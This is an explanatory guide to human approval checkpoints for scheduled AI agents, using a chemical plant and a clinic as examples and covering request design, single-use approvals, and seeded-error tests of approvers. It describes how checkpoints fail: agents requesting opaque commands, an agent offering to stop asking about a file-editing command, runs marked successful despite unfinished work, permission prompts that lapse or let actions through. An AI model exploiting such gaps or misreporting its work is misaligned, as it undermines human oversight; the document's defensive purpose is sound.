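In the clinic's holding state, the patient keeps taking the current dose, the pharmacy has received nothing, and the record shows the request as pending. If the patient phones to ask about the tablets, a receptionist who can't see the pending request might start a second one. The patient can stay on the current dose only until the tablets run out, so the clinic's software should calculate that date for each patient and sort the queue by it, earliest first. For a drug that prevents seizures, where missing even a few doses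 can be dangerous, the clinic would want an earlier deadline and a shorter wait before it tries a second clinician.

Continuing the current treatment is not always safe. The patient's potassium of 4.9 is within the normal range, so another week on lisinopril is probably acceptable. A result of 6.5 would be dangerous, and each additional tablet could raise it further. The clinic would then have no safe holding state, so a fixed rule should make the software phone the on-call clinician that night, regardless of what the agent proposed.

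### How scheduled agents behave in practice

Companies that sell scheduled agents have tried several ways to handle an absent approver. In spring 2026, according to Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, scheduled runs of Claude Code in the cloud had no approval prompts. Runs were instead limited in what they could reach. By default, for example, a run could save changes only to separate branches (parallel copies of the code), which a person could review before merging.

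By November, the second model, a classifier, allowed or blocked many actions that would otherwise have needed a person's approval. Some actions still wait for a person, including any that match an "ask" rule set by the user. A run also stops for a person after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. The stored prompt doesn't count as consent.

Two details of the product could cause trouble for an organisation. Each scheduled task belongs to one person's account and isn't shared with colleagues, which suggests that nobody else can answer a waiting request if its owner is on holiday. The list of past runs labels only those that failed or were cancelled. A run counts as successful if the session ended without a reported failure, even when the agent couldn't do part of the work, so a user has to open the run to check whether everything was done.

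When one of OpenAI's scheduled coding runs, called Codex automations, tries to act outside its permitted area, the attempt usually fails without anyone receiving a request, whereas other systems would wait for an answer. This amounts to immediate cancellation, which is safe as long as the missing work isn't urgent. If an administrator forbids running without approval, the automation follows the approval settings of the user's selected mode. OpenAI has also introduced a review in which a separate OpenAI agent grades requests to act outside the permitted area.

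By contrast, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a task may need approval to send a message or change outside data, and it then pauses until the user reviews it. Tasks can also start when an email or other event arrives, but OpenAI tells healthcare customers not to use these event-triggered tasks for protected health information, so the clinic couldn't use them for its renewals.

Users complain when a run waits unexpectedly. In *Scheduled Tasks waiting on approvals... in the middle of the night!*, jld, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, describes waking up to find that a scheduled task had been waiting for permission to use its tools. jld wanted to approve a whole group of tools in advance but couldn't find a way to do it. The halt may have worked as designed, but nobody had decided beforehand which actions needed approval, so the run stopped for tools that jld would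 gladly have allowed.

A halt can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Background subagent can get stuck when permission prompt disappears*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that the approval button vanished and left a background agent waiting indefinitely, with no sign in the list of agents that it needed attention. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and suggested, among other workarounds, letting approved types of command run automatically, which avoids the stuck request by removing the checkpoint.

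The same user later reported that a command needing permission had run, although the user was sure they hadn't clicked "Allow". Staff treated this as a separate and more serious problem and asked for a recording. The cause remains unclear. Cursor has since changed its list of agents to show which ones are waiting for approval. Anyone testing a checkpoint should check for both failures by closing the approval window without answering, then confirming that the request is still in the queue and the action hasn't happened.

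## Writing the approval request and limiting what an approval permits

The supervisor has to know what an approval will do. At 06:00, the supervisor opens a proposal that the agent wrote four hours earlier from readings the supervisor hasn't seen. The request therefore has to include what the supervisor needs to judge the action, and after approval the software has to carry out only that action.

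### What a request must show

A bad request for the feed cut might read:

> Reactor cooling is degrading. The agent recommends optimising the feed rate to protect the equipment. Approve?

This doesn't identify the reactor, the size of the change or the time it would start. A good request for the same action, with invented figures, would be:

| | |
|---|---|
| Target | Reactor 2, feed setpoint FC-201 |
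| Current state (02:00) | Feed 12.0 tonnes an hour; cooling valve 80% open |
| Exact change | Set feed to 11.4 tonnes an hour at 06:30 |
| Expected effect | Valve closes to about 74% within an hour; output falls by 14 tonnes a day |
| Evidence | Valve went from 55% to 80% open in three weeks at constant feed; cooling-water pressure normal (readings attached) |
| Checks passed | Permitted range; step size; 24-hour simulation |
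| Checks failed or not done | First version (10.9) was below the minimum feed; today's orders not checked, because the agent has no access to them |
| How to undo it | Set feed back to 12.0; the lost output is not recoverable |
| If nobody acts | Feed stays at 12.0 and this request lapses at 06:30; at the present rate the valve reaches 95% in about 12 days |

The line about orders reminds the supervisor of the tanker that has to leave full at noon. The last line gives a reason to say no. If the valve has 12 days left and the exchanger is due for cleaning on Thursday, the supervisor may prefer to keep full production until then, an option the bad request doesn't mention.

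The approver also needs options other than approving. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, recommends a visible way to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority.

The agent shouldn't write the whole request. Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean*, argues that the approval screen should take its critical details from the same structured description that the software will enforce. At the plant, the harness would fill in the target, value and time from the saved action, and the current state from the plant's data system. The agent would write only its explanation, in a field labelled as the agent's. If the agent also filled in the value, the screen could show 11.4 while the saved action contained 11.0.

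A clinician with forty renewals to review can't read nine lines about each. The request should show the exact change and any failed check first, with the supporting readings one click away. Any fact that could change the decision, such as a rise in potassium, should also be on the first screen.

### Why a command's text is not its effect

Coding agents often show the approver the exact command they want to run, which can still reveal very little about what will happen. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing people's files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to go ahead without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. (Some reports involved both.)

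In one case, an agent asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever program the file contains. In another, the user wanted to replace one word in a file, and OpenAI's Codex asked for approval of a long script that wrapped the edit in error handling and a search. Codex also offered to stop asking about "sed -i", the editing command inside the script. A user who accepted would have let the agent edit any file that way. These reports show that a person can read a prompt and still not know what it permits. They don't show how often approvals fail, because they are only the cases that people chose to publish.

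Zhong and colleagues built a file system that lets a command run but keeps its changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of the files the command changed or deleted. The researchers tested the system on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. In eight, the agent saw the list of changes and undid the damage itself. In the other three, it took the damage for normal behaviour, but a user could still have rejected the changes. No user took part, so the test doesn't show whether a person would have noticed the damage.

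Plant operators can't try a feed cut on the real reactor and then discard the result. The closest substitute is a simulation, so the good request includes the predicted valve position as well as the setpoint. For the clinic, "ninety 10 mg tablets" also means three months of treatment before the next renewal, so the request should give the date the tablets run out.

### Single, grouped and editable approvals

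*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent is running, mostly for one command or tool call at a time. Other designs group related actions under one decision or ask the user to approve a plan. Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve its plan and later the finished code.

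Grouping actions under one approval saves clicks but prevents the reviewer from treating them differently. If the clinic put 40 renewals under one button, the clinician would have to refuse 39 good ones to stop a bad one, and with patients waiting might approve them all. Grouping makes sense for actions that are safe only together, such as lowering a reactor's feed and its heating. Approving a plan leaves even more undecided. A supervisor who agrees to "clean the exchanger this week" hasn't agreed to a date or a contractor's price, so the actual order still needs approval.

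Software can present several actions together and still collect a separate decision on each. By default, LangGraph matches decisions to actions by their order, which risks the mix-up mentioned earlier. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a newer mode that gives each action its own request and identifier. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

The designs also differ in the answers they accept, the simplest being yes or no. Many products add an option to remember the answer, which Wang and colleagues criticise because each use widens what the agent may do without asking. A few let the approver edit the action. AWS offers two options. One is a yes-or-no confirmation that shows the function and its input values. The other returns the call to the customer's application, which can change the values, run more checks or reject the call.

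A supervisor who can only approve or reject a proposal of 11.4 tonnes an hour, but wants 11.7, has to reject it and wait for another. Editing the proposal is quicker, but changing one field can make another wrong. For example, if a clinician halves a lisinopril dose by changing "one tablet a day" to "half a tablet a day" but leaves the quantity at ninety, the patient gets six months' supply instead of three. The edited order has to pass the automated checks again, and the clinician should see the complete new version before approving it.

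LangChain advises approvers to keep edits to a proposed call small, because a large one may lead the model to rethink its approach and perhaps repeat the action. Its software adds a note telling the model that a reviewer replaced the call and that it must not send the original again. The model may ignore this note, so the executor should also refuse the original call.

The approval request needs a separate button for refusal. LangChain has a "respond" option for answering an agent's questions, and the model receives the answer as a successful result. If the supervisor typed "No, wait for Thursday" there, the feed wouldn't change, but the agent might treat the change as made.

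Wang and colleagues found that the most detailed displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, usually accompany file edits and plans. Prompts to approve a single command are much more common, and they tend to show only the command or the question "Allow this action?" Their survey relies on public documents and includes no user studies, so it can't show which design leads to better decisions. Approvers sometimes miss errors even when the request is clear.

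### Why an approval must cover one exact action

Suppose the supervisor approves the feed cut at 06:05, to start at 06:30. Several things could go wrong before the change takes effect or afterwards:

| Problem | Plant | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The action changes | The agent recalculates and sends 11.0 instead of 11.4 | The agent substitutes a different tablet strength |
| The facts change | A cooling pump fails | A new kidney result arrives |
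| Someone withdraws the authority | The production manager forbids feed changes during a test | The clinic suspends the clinician's right to prescribe |
| The agent reuses the approval | It cuts the feed again the next night | It orders another ninety tablets |

Other fields solved parts of this problem long before AI agents. Gervais cites the European rule for online payments, under which an approval code is valid only for a specific amount and payee. WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 Control Model* describes "select before operate", a procedure for switching electrical equipment. A control program selects a switch, which reserves it for that program, and must then operate it within a time limit. In a stricter version, the selection also includes the exact value. Because the reservation locks out everyone else, an agent's executor should select the equipment after approval, not when the agent makes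 its proposal at 02:00.

Cleaning the heat exchanger would normally need a permit to work. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains in *Permits to work* that a permit authorises certain people to do specific work within a specified time, with further declarations where necessary if a new shift takes over or the work runs late. HSE also warns in *Why are permit to work systems important?* that issuing a permit does not by itself make a job safe.

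Agent software often falls short of these precedents. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that the action could still change after approval in four of the eight agent runtimes (the programs that run agents) where this could be measured.

### Limiting an approval step by step

For the feed cut, the software would do the following:

1. At 02:00, save the complete action and calculate its fingerprint, which is a hash of the target, the new value, the start time and the conditions that must hold.
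2. At 06:05, record who approved it, when, and the fingerprint of the version on the screen.
3. Set the approval to expire at 06:45.
4. At 06:30, mark the approval as used, provided that nothing has used it already.
5. Recalculate the fingerprint of the action it is about to send and compare it with the approved one. Then check again that the facts and the supervisor's authority still hold. If anything fails, cancel the action and ask for a new approval.

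The fingerprint has to come from a standard form of the action, with fixed units and a fixed order, so that 11.4 and 11.40 don't count as different actions. Investigators need the record to include the version, because "approved, 06:05" doesn't show whether the supervisor saw 11.4 or 11.7. Tsipursky recommends that the record also identify the agent and the limits of its authority.

A saved action can be out of date by the time someone approves it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes resuming from a saved copy of the call, but a copy made at 02:00 keeps the facts from 02:00, even if they are wrong by 06:30. That design also lets the agent work on other tasks while it waits, and one of them might change something the proposal depends on.

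The expiry should reflect how quickly the facts change. If a measurement drifts at a rate *r* and the approval is sound while it stays within *w* of its approved value, the approval should last no longer than

$$t = \frac{w}{r}$$

With a margin of 3 percentage points and a valve that opens by 1.2 points a day, the approval would expire after two and a half days. If a failing pump made the valve open by 5 points an hour, the approval would expire after 36 minutes. The executor can read the valve again, so expiry is most useful for facts that no sensor measures, such as what the supervisor knew about the day's orders. Expiry can also keep old requests from piling up.

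A single-use approval needs a rule for what happens after a failure, and two sources describe rules that prevent a second action. In *Agenra* (2026), a permit covers one exact call and is spent once the software sends that call, even if the tool then fails. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* gives an example with more room for retries, in which an identical retry after a lost reply creates nothing new, much as with an idempotency key.

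Rechecking must not change whether an action needs approval. In LangChain, developers can write a rule that selects which calls to hold for approval, and LangChain runs the rule again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer selects the call, the action goes ahead even if the reviewer rejected it. Suppose a plant holds feed changes for approval only between 22:00 and 06:00. The agent requests a feed cut during those hours, and the supervisor rejects it at 06:10. The rule no longer applies, so the cut goes ahead anyway. The rule must therefore give the same result both times, so it can't depend on conditions such as the current time.

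An approved action can also have effects that nobody approved. Releasing the cleaning order, for example, might automatically book a contractor. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes a database change provisionally, lists everything that changed, and makes it permanent only if the list matches the approved result. In tests on 12 business tasks, with faults such as missing or altered values, it blocked all 117 wrong results and accepted every correct run. A simpler safeguard, which discards the work only if a tool reports an error, let all 117 through. The method requires someone to specify the right result exactly and in advance. It also can't hold back every outside action, such as a payment, for inspection. When it can't, it checks the result afterwards and stops any later steps if that result is wrong or unknown.

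### The excavator study

*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests many of these limits together on a simulated 30-tonne excavator directed by a language model. An operator sets the permitted actions and sites. If a proposed movement fits them and passes physical checks, the software issues a one-use lease. No one reviews individual movements, so the study tests how well software enforces permission but doesn't test people's judgment of requests.

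The lease records the action, the exact path of the movement, the operator's instructions, the machine's position, a tolerance for drift and an expiry time. Just before the machine moves, the software confirms that the lease is genuine, unexpired and unused. It compares the action, the path and the operator's current instructions with those in the lease, checks again that the operator permits the action, and checks that the machine's joints have not drifted beyond the tolerance. It then marks the lease as used and sends the movement. A lock prevents the operator's permission from changing during these steps.

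The researchers ran 552 attacks and 120 legitimate requests. The full method allowed no unauthorised movements and accepted all the legitimate requests. A second version made every check at approval, but before the movement it confirmed only that the lease was genuine, unexpired and unused. It allowed 120 unauthorised movements because it missed changes since approval to the permission, the instructions, the target or the machine's state. Even if a lease expires and can be used only once, the facts and the authority therefore still need to be checked again before the movement.

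A third version required the machine to be in exactly the same state as at approval. It stopped every attack but rejected 24 of the 120 legitimate requests because the machine had drifted by 4 mm, which was within the test's 10 mm tolerance. In separate tests with a full bucket, all 52 delayed movements involved some drift, so this version would have rejected every one.

The plant needs a tolerance for the same reason. A change in the valve from 80.0% open at approval to 80.3% at 06:30 shouldn't cancel the feed cut. An engineer might set the limits at 75% and 85%, because the cut may be unnecessary below 75% and too small above 85%.

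Heydari Shahna and colleagues also withdrew permission after the movement had begun, by closing the site where the excavator was about to dump its load. When the software checked permission only before the movement, the excavator completed it and dropped up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil on the closed site. The full method also checked every hundredth of a second during the movement. If the site closed before dumping began, no soil fell there. If it closed during the dump, the software curled the bucket back, and at most 0.33 cubic metres landed on the site, including soil already in the air.

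The software also needs to plan how it stops the machine. When it simply froze the machine in mid-swing with a full bucket, the swing motor reached its limit and the machine swung back by up to 25 degrees. The planned stop almost eliminated this swing-back. During a dump, however, slightly less soil fell when the software simply froze the machine, at most 0.24 cubic metres. A real machine might spill a little more, because the simulation paused while the software calculated each stop, typically for about a seventh of a second.

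In the plant example, suppose the executor is gradually lowering the feed from 12.0 and the supervisor withdraws approval when the feed reaches 11.7. Holding the feed there may be safer than jumping back to 12.0, and an engineer should decide which to do before the run starts.

### A kidney result that arrives after approval

The clinician approves the lisinopril renewal at 08:00, and the clinic's software is due to send it when the pharmacy opens at 09:30. At 09:00 the laboratory reports that the patient's eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, has fallen from 74 to 48.

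The prescription still matches its fingerprint, and the approval is unexpired and unused, so it would pass those checks. Revalidation stops it because the approval also lists the facts it was based on, including the eGFR of 74. At 09:30 the executor looks up the latest eGFR, finds 48, cancels the approval and sends the clinician a new request with both results at the top. The clinician may lower the dose, repeat the test or approve the same prescription again, since stopping a blood-pressure drug has risks too. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example in which a company blocks a supplier after approving its invoice, which invalidates the approval.

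If the new result were 72, another review would probably waste the clinician's time. The clinic's doctors could decide in advance to let a renewal go ahead if the eGFR is above 60 and has fallen by less than 10% (these limits are invented). Tying the approval to a version number for the whole patient record would be too strict, because the approval would lapse whenever a receptionist corrected a phone number.

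Revalidation finds only results that have reached the record. If the laboratory had reported at 10:00, the prescription would already have gone to the pharmacy. The software should therefore look for tests that are still pending, and the request at 08:00 should have shown that a kidney result was due that day. The patient had more than a week of tablets left and could have waited for the result.

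For results that arrive after the prescription has gone out, the clinic needs a separate rule that compares each new result with recent prescriptions and alerts the clinician.

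## Measuring whether approvers catch errors

Software can make sure that a clinic sends only the prescription the clinician approved, but if the clinician overlooked a wrong dose, the software will send the wrong dose. The value of a checkpoint therefore depends on *d*, the chance that an approver notices a wrong proposal. An approval log doesn't contain this number, because a missed error looks the same as a correct approval. To measure *d*, someone has to give approvers proposals with known errors and count how many they reject.

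### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test on people who approve a coding agent's commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

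The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier that can replace human approval in Claude Code blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

Because there were so many testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. How far the result applies to other approvers is much less certain. The testers had little at stake, and someone protecting their own company's database might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual.

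The fall during a session could also have more than one explanation. Testers who click through prompts fastest may be the ones who reach fifty prompts soonest, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous command appeared. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer could score 100% by blocking everything, and such a reviewer would be useless. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since the article announces that the classifier is becoming the default.

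The plant's supervisor reviews only six proposals a night, compared with the testers' 50 prompts, sees the evidence for each one, and knows the reactor and is responsible for it. The clinician, with forty mostly routine renewals and thirty seconds for each, is closer to the testers. Neither workplace should adopt 13.6% as its own catch rate, but the figure is a good reason not to assume that *d* is high. In the earlier example, one action in two hundred is wrong, a wrong action costs $20,000 and a halt costs $20. A catch rate of 13.6% would then save only $13.60 per halt, which is less than the halt costs.

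### Why a high approval rate proves little

In ordinary use, Anthropic reports, people reject only 3% of Claude Code's requests for a single permission, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The company takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. Its experiment makes that plausible, but the rate alone doesn't prove it. If *p* is the share of proposals that are wrong and *f* the share of good proposals that the approver rejects, the approval rate is

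$$A = 1 - pd - (1-p)f$$

If approvers never reject a good proposal (*f* = 0), a 97% approval rate could mean that the approver catches every error from an agent that gets 3% of its proposals wrong. It could also mean that the approver catches only one in five errors from an agent that gets 15% wrong, and so lets through 12 errors in every 100 proposals.

The gap between single prompts and plans is ambiguous for the same reason. Users may well read plans more carefully, but plans also involve more choices, and a user can reject a sound plan because they prefer a different one.

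A careful reviewer can approve most of the orders they check. *A Methodological Assessment of Pharmacist Therapeutic Intervention Documentation* reports that 52 pharmacists at a hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, intervened 14,144 times in about 155,649 orders over three months, or in 9.1% of them. They let the rest through without comment, presumably because most of those orders were fine.

A lower approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that approvers are catching errors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people with no software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 11 required by the day's tasks and seven that went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the required actions and 40% (96 of 238) of those that went too far. Their overall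 approval rate works out to about 73%, which could be mistaken for careful review if the two kinds of action aren't measured separately.

Even this separation depends on what counts as an error. Thirty of the 34 participants allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some may have wanted the phone call. An organisation that tests its approvers therefore has to decide in advance which proposals they should reject.

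A long run of approvals is not good evidence that people trust the agent, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

### Missed errors in clinical care

Clinicians also miss errors in AI output, though they have more training and more at stake than the testers in Anthropic's experiment. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained significant errors. One draft treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five physicians noticed. At least 65% of the physicians missed any given error, and one physician caught all four.

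Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts without edits, so for each flawed draft, at least a fifth of them must have edited it but left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that the approver found the problem. The physicians' opinions were no better as evidence, since 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

The researchers suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. This can only be part of the explanation, because people also follow advice that is often wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms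 correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Choosing senior approvers should help, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for the trial in *Trust or Verify?*. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group's diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3%, compared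 with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% interval 8 to 20). The group received sound advice on the other three cases, so its loss of accuracy on the flawed ones was probably larger than the average.

These are simulations, and real practice sometimes looks better. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots clinicians used few AI-drafted messages and edited nearly all of them before sending. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. As with drafted orders, it probably helps that the clinician has just heard the conversation. According to the same review, human readers, too, may find omissions especially hard to spot.

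Pharmacists who verify medication orders do a job much like that of a human approver at a checkpoint, so their errors are useful evidence on workload. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* covers 1,887,751 orders and 50 pharmacists between July 2011 and June 2012. The error rate rose with the number of orders each pharmacist verified per shift. According to Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs*, the risk was highest above 400 orders, which would leave less than 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. The errors were spread across 31 of the 50 pharmacists.

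However, the study doesn't provide a catch rate. Its 92 errors (4.87 per 100,000 orders) include only mistakes that someone noticed and voluntarily reported, and nobody knows how many wrong orders the pharmacists faced. Busy shifts may also differ from quiet ones in other ways. Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely?* (2015) reports that the evening shift had the highest error rate and the night shift the lowest.

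### Testing approvers with seeded errors

A seeded error is a deliberately wrong proposal that someone places in the approval queue and blocks from taking effect. Because the organisation knows how many it planted, it can calculate the share that approvers catch. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend using invented failures, outputs already known to be bad and replays of past near misses. At the clinic, a test might go like this:

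1. Two senior clinicians write the errors and agree, with plenty of time, on what is wrong with each. They leave out mistakes that the automated checks would stop, because those never reach an approver. They include omissions, such as a renewal request that leaves out a recent hospital letter.
2. The software presents each seed exactly like a real proposal. If it uses a real patient's details, it keeps the genuine renewal aside and submits that one afterwards.
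3. The executor holds a list of the seeds and refuses to send any of them. The approver's screen can't read this list. Someone tests the block before the first seed goes in.
4. The software inserts about one seed a day at a random place in the queue.
5. It records the decision, the time it took, any edits and the reason for a rejection.
6. As soon as the clinician has decided, the software reveals the seed and explains the error.

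Revealing that a proposal was false is needed for safety as well as for teaching, because people can act on it in ways the executor can't block. A supervisor who believes an invented report of a clogged exchanger might lower the feed by hand, and a clinician might phone the patient. For the same reason, a plant shouldn't use a false proposal that could prompt someone to act before the software reveals it.

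Approvers should know that some errors are seeded, but not when to expect them. Secret tests would be more realistic, but the loss of trust would probably outweigh that benefit. Knowing about the seeded errors may make approvers more alert, which is welcome, but the measured catch rate then holds only while the seeding continues.

The other records help to explain the catch rate:

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
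|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the request | A request can stay open while the approver does something else |
| Edits | Whether approvers engage with the details | An edit can leave the error in place |
| Rejections | Sudden changes, or large differences between approvers | The rate also depends on how often the agent is wrong |
| Reasons | Whether the approver found the actual error | People may pick the first reason on a menu |

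A rejection counts as a catch only if the reason matches the planted error. If the clinician rejects a planted proposal with a doubled dose because the pharmacy's address looks old, the clinician has missed the dose error and would have approved it with a current address. The clinic also needs to check a sample of the rejections of real proposals, because an approver can raise the catch rate by rejecting more proposals overall, including good ones.

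*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a draft framework for banks in which an agent counts as working under human approval only if the approval log shows that people take time over decisions and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, the bank must classify the agent as more autonomous, whatever its settings are. The rule is sensible, but people would also make few edits and rejections if the agent were very reliable. The results from seeded errors, which Hsu and colleagues also suggest using, should therefore count most.

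To find out why approvers miss many seeds, Reid and colleagues would compare what reviewers catch under normal workload with what they can establish when they have enough time. Suppose the clinician catches 18 of 30 seeds during the morning rush. If the clinician's colleagues catch 28 when they have ten minutes for each, lack of time is a likely cause. If they also catch only 18, the requests probably lack the necessary information, and more time won't help.

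### How much a test can prove

Suppose approvers catch 24 of 30 seeded errors, or 80%. With so few seeds, luck has a large influence on the result. Wilson's formula, a standard method for such cases, gives a 95% interval of

$$\frac{\hat{d} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{d}(1-\hat{d})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the observed rate, *n* the number of seeds and *z* is 1.96. For 24 of 30, the interval runs from about 63% to 90%. For 240 of 300, it would run from 75% to 84%.

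Whether 30 seeds are enough depends on the catch rate needed to make a halt worthwhile. If that rate is 20%, as in the earlier example, 30 are enough, because even the bottom of the range is well above it. If the rate is 70%, the test is inconclusive.

The clinic can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose that during the test the clinician correctly rejected 16 real renewals. If the catch rate was 80%, there were 20 wrong renewals in total, and four reached the pharmacy. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 80% gives a range of about two to nine missed errors. The weakest point of the method is its assumption that the seeds are about as hard to spot as real errors.

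A single catch rate can also hide an important difference between types of error. A result of 24 out of 30 could mean that approvers caught all 15 wrong doses but only nine of the 15 omissions. Results for individual approvers are even less reliable. An approver who catches six out of six errors could have a true catch rate as low as 61%, so a clinic shouldn't rank its staff on a handful of seeded errors.

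At one seed per working day, the clinic needs six weeks to collect 30. The plant has only six proposals a night, so supervisors would soon come to expect a daily seed. At one seed a week, the plant would need about seven months.

### Which remedies work

A common proposal is for approvers to form their own judgement before they see the agent's. The clinician would read the patient's record and enter a dose before the software showed the renewal. The evidence for this is indirect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without any. Correct advice helped them greatly, so the aim is to delay the advice rather than remove it. Doing this for all forty renewals would take most of the morning, but the clinic could do it for a random four. Reid and colleagues recommend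 keeping some decisions for people to preserve their skills, and the random four would also serve that purpose.

There is better evidence for warning people about doubtful advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Explaining the advice is less dependable, because explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

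Giving approvers more information also helps them catch errors. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original restriction, the relevant history and the combined effect of the action approved 24%. Approvals of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%, and the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds, which would add about 11 minutes over forty renewals. Most of the improvement came from the added information, since volunteers who saw the same facts in a plain log approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests. The further improvement from the better layout could be chance. The volunteers also had far more reason to be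 suspicious than most approvers do, because half the requests were unsafe.

A second approver tends to add less than expected because reviewers often miss the same errors. Two people who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were independent. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers blocked six of those. They would have blocked about 16 if the two had missed commands independently. Two clinicians who read the same incomplete summary are also likely to miss the same errors, so the second should work from the original record and shouldn't see the first one's decision.

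The closest clinical evidence is *Effect of Pharmacy Student Peer Supervision*, a before-and-after study of 317 medication lists that pharmacy students compiled for newly admitted patients. When a fellow student supervised the work, the pharmacist corrected an average of 0.9 errors per list, down from 1.5, and the pharmacist's time fell from 23 minutes to 11. The supervising students had probably removed many errors already, but the pharmacist may also have searched less thoroughly because someone had checked the list, and so missed some errors. Adding a few deliberate errors after the student's check would have tested whether the pharmacist was missing more.

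Evidence from hospital pharmacy gives some support for rapid feedback. ECRI's *Pharmacotherapy Alerting System Reduces Order-Verification Errors* (2013) describes a 900-bed hospital where software checked orders that pharmacists had just verified and alerted them to possible errors. The alerts, together with prompt feedback after each one, improved the pharmacists' accuracy. Telling approvers about a seeded error immediately after they review it works in a similar way, but it teaches them only about the kinds of error in the test.

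Shorter sessions and rotation seem sensible given the tired testers and busy pharmacists, but neither study tested a break or a change of reviewer. Even a break that fully restored the testers would only return them to their early rate of about 17%. With rotation at the plant, a supervisor from another unit won't know the reactor as well.

The clinic could test shorter sessions itself by having the clinician review the renewals in two batches of twenty, instead of one of forty, on randomly chosen days. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, the clinic would need about 80 seeded errors under each arrangement. At one seeded error per working day, the test would take nearly eight months.

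## Calculating approval delay and reducing it

A proposal usually spends much longer waiting for an approver than under review. An organisation can estimate this wait before it adds a checkpoint, from the number of proposals and the time a person needs to review each. It should make the estimate before choosing how to reduce the wait, because a change that almost empties one queue may hardly shorten another.

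### How long a proposal waits

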